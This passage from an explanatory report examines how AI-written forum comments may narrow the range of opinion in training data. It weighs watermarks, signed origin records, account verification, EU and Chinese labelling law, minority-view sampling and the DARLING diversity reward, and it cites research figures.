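This is only indirect evidence about opinion, because an encyclopedia contains little disagreement and the researchers measured repeated phrases rather than missing views. Weighting also keeps the detector's biases, though in a milder form. Writing by second-language writers would appear less often, while text that looked clearly human could appear up to ten times.

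### Watermarks

A watermark avoids guessing from style. The company that runs the model hides a statistical pattern in the text as the model generates it, and later checks for the pattern with a secret key. Google uses one such system, SynthID-Text, in its chatbot Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues describe how it picks each token:

1. The software combines the previous four tokens with the secret key to produce a random seed.
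2. The seed gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament.
3. The model draws a set of candidates from its usual probabilities, eight of them for a three-round tournament. They meet in pairs, the higher score wins, and ties go to chance. The last one left becomes the next token.

Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores. They average about 0.5 in human text because the writer knew nothing about them. In watermarked text, the average is higher.

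A single round shows why length matters. If the two candidates are the same token half the time, the winner scores 1 with probability 5/8, compared with 1/2 for human text. Over 25 tokens, about the length of the edited comment on Mill Street, roughly one human text in nine would score as high by chance. Over 200 tokens, about one in 4,000 would. The researchers mostly used 30 rounds, which gives much more evidence per token, though each extra round adds less than the one before.

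The watermark also depends on there being more than one plausible next token. When one word is nearly certain to come next, the candidates are all the same and the tournament changes nothing. Dathathri and colleagues note that next-word predictions tend to be more certain in larger models, and that training on human preferences can make them more so. A chatbot that gives everyone almost the same sentence about local businesses is therefore harder to watermark than one whose answers vary, so some of the most uniform text on a forum may carry the weakest watermark.

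Users don't seem to notice the watermark. In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings barely differed with and without it. The watermark somewhat reduced the variety between responses, because the same four tokens always produce the same scores, which push different answers towards the same next word.

The main advantage of filtering by watermark is that false alarms shouldn't depend on how a person writes. But the filter could still remove the opinions of second-language writers. Many people use chatbots to correct or translate their own comments, and even a perfectly accurate watermark detector would flag those comments for removal.

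Watermark detection also misses a lot of model-written text. Paraphrasing weakens watermarks, and a developer can't enforce them on open-weight models, which people run on their own machines. Google's key detects only text from Google's systems, and an attacker who works out the watermark's pattern can remove or forge it. Someone could in principle add a forged watermark to opponents' comments to keep those comments out of training sets.

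### Signed records and verified accounts

A signed record of origin is a statement attached to a file, such as "an AI system made this at 10:42", with a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone alters the file or the statement. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, says C2PA is the only current technology that meets the European Union's description of such records.

Records of origin work better for photographs than for comments, because the record is lost when someone copies text from a chatbot into a forum. Even images often lose theirs, as *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) points out, because social media sites strip the data when people upload files. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a person made something.

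Platforms can instead verify account holders by asking for a phone number, an identity document or a live video, and limit each person to one account. That would make it harder for a marketing firm to run five hundred accounts, and would help a developer count people rather than comments. It wouldn't stop a verified user from pasting in a chatbot's paragraph. It might also drive away people who would post an unpopular opinion only under a name nobody could trace, whose views a developer has particular reason to keep.

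Asking other users to spot machine-made posts has a similar drawback. Elmas studied a Reddit community that judges whether pictures, videos and audio are real. Among posts with known answers, it wrongly judged 55 of 166 real posts to be AI-generated and missed 24 of 119 AI-generated ones. It misjudged real posts more often as the year went on. If people grow suspicious of comments in the same way, a filter based on their reports would remove more and more human writing.

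### What the law gives trainers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. The duty applies to new systems from 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market before then have until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

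The code requires little marking of short text, so it may be less useful to developers than it seems. Free text can't carry a signed record, so a watermark alone is enough, and very short text needs no mark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) gives the threshold as 200 tokens, but Lomba and Sequeira Roldão's *The transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) gives it as 200 characters.

The difference matters a good deal for forums. The generic agents in the simulated Reddit threads described earlier averaged 79 words per comment, which is about 100 tokens but well over 400 characters. A typical comment would therefore need no watermark on Freshfields' account but would need one on the other. The Mill Street comment needs no watermark on either account.

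Editing is another gap. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that the duty excludes systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. The draft guidelines put spelling, grammar and "quality improvements" outside the rules, according to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026). The resident asked a chatbot to improve her comment and it added a concession she hadn't made, which a lawyer could argue falls on either side of the exclusion.

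Visible labels won't help much. The Act's labelling duty for published text covers matters of public interest, but exempts text that has had human review and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The duty applies to "deployers", which excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Garina adds that it generally doesn't apply to platforms that only host other people's content either.

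Developers may not be able to read existing watermarks. Lomba and Sequeira Roldão report that the code restricts detection tools for free text to specialists, because the method is less reliable for such text. The groups that Freshfields lists as having guaranteed free access include regulators, journalists and independent researchers, but not companies that train models. For now, European law gives developers hardly any help in identifying model-written forum comments. This could improve after 2 February 2027, when signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They may do this through a shared detector run by a group of signatories, which a developer could build into its filter.

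China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms more responsibility. AI services must add visible labels to generated content and hidden labels to file metadata. People must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and platforms must check for labels and add a notice to posts that are, or appear to be, AI-generated. Developers could easily use a notice attached to the post. But pasted text has no hidden label, so the notice depends on the user declaring it honestly or on the platform's detector, which is prone to the errors described above.

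### What a perfect filter would miss

Even removing every model-written comment would affect only the second step of the loop, where developers collect text. It wouldn't change post-training, where Olmo 3's Think models lost most of their variety. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites other research that traces this kind of loss to the data developers use in post-training.

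Nor would it remove chatbots' opinions that people have put in their own words. The remaining measures don't try to establish who wrote what.

Keeping old human text and adding new human text both act on the second and third links, collection and training. They have the strongest experimental support of all the measures, since both slowed or limited the damage in most of the retraining experiments. But the new text has to come from people whose opinions still differ. A developer could pay residents of many towns to write about local disputes without a chatbot, though people hired online may use one anyway.

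### Sampling minority views on purpose

A developer can also choose comments by the view they express. If the market-day view makes up 2% of the comments on Mill Street, the developer could raise it to 5% of the training text. In the earlier example, where a model writes 100 posts for its successor, the chance that none expresses the view would then fall from 13% to 0.6%.

This is also a change to collection and training, and it has drawbacks. The model would overstate how popular the market-day view is, which would mislead someone who asks what the town thinks, though it would help someone who wants to know the range of views. The developer also has to find the view before raising its share, and software that sorts comments is least reliable on rare opinions. Because only two comments express this view, the training set would repeat the same two people.

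The evidence is limited. Rios-Sialer describes two approaches as early proposals: selecting data for diversity, and pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models reflect many people's values. The calculation above shows how deliberate sampling should counter random loss, but sampling would help less if the model kept favouring the majority's answer every time it wrote.

### Rewarding different answers

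That tendency is the target of DARLING, a method that changes the reward in post-training. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each answer for quality alone, so a model can do well by giving its safest answer every time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, had the model write eight answers to each prompt. A classifier then decided which of them meant the same thing. The reward for each answer was

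*quality × diversity*

where diversity depends on the share of the other seven answers that differ from it.

Suppose six of eight answers about Mill Street recommend a weekend trial, one opposes any closure and one proposes market days. Each weekend answer differs from two of the other seven, so with a quality of 0.9 it scores 0.9 × 2/7, or 0.26. The market-day answer differs from all seven, so it scores 0.6 with a quality of only 0.6. A nonsensical answer would also differ from the rest, but with a quality of 0.1 it would score just 0.1. Multiplying quality by difference prevents an answer from scoring well just by being strange.

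The researchers trained two of Meta's Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat. The table gives the average number of distinct answers to a prompt on a test of novelty, and how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to a reference model's:

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
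| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None added | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | Quality reward only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The smaller model lost more than half of its distinct answers when training rewarded only quality. Training with DARLING preserved them and also produced better answers, perhaps because a model that tries more approaches finds more good ones. When asked where to shop for a leather wallet, the larger model originally answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it named three different shops in four answers.

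This is the strongest evidence that developers can reduce narrowing in post-training without giving up quality. DARLING acts on the third link, where the model learns, so it also affects what the model later writes on forums and tells its users. But Li and colleagues tested it on general requests, creative writing and mathematics, not on contested opinions. The two Llama models had been through post-training before the experiment, so the table doesn't show whether DARLING can restore the variety their base models had. DARLING's quality score also comes from a reward model, a type of evaluator that Kim and colleagues found to favour common arguments. If the reward model scores the market-day proposal low enough, the bonus for being different won't make up for it.

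A reward for difference could also encourage views that nobody holds. Checking four positions on car-free streets would be harder than checking four shops, because it would require comparing the positions with what residents think. The coverage and validity measures described earlier are meant for this comparison.

### Several models in use

Using several independent models affects the first and fourth links, where models write comments and people consult them. It also affects training, because forums then supply text from different models. Retraining experiments suggest that this helps performance and variety of writing, but they have not yet shown that it helps preserve variety of opinion.

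The benefit depends on the models differing in substance, and models from rival companies may not. A regulator or a town library that wanted to preserve variety would have to compare the models' answers rather than just count the companies.
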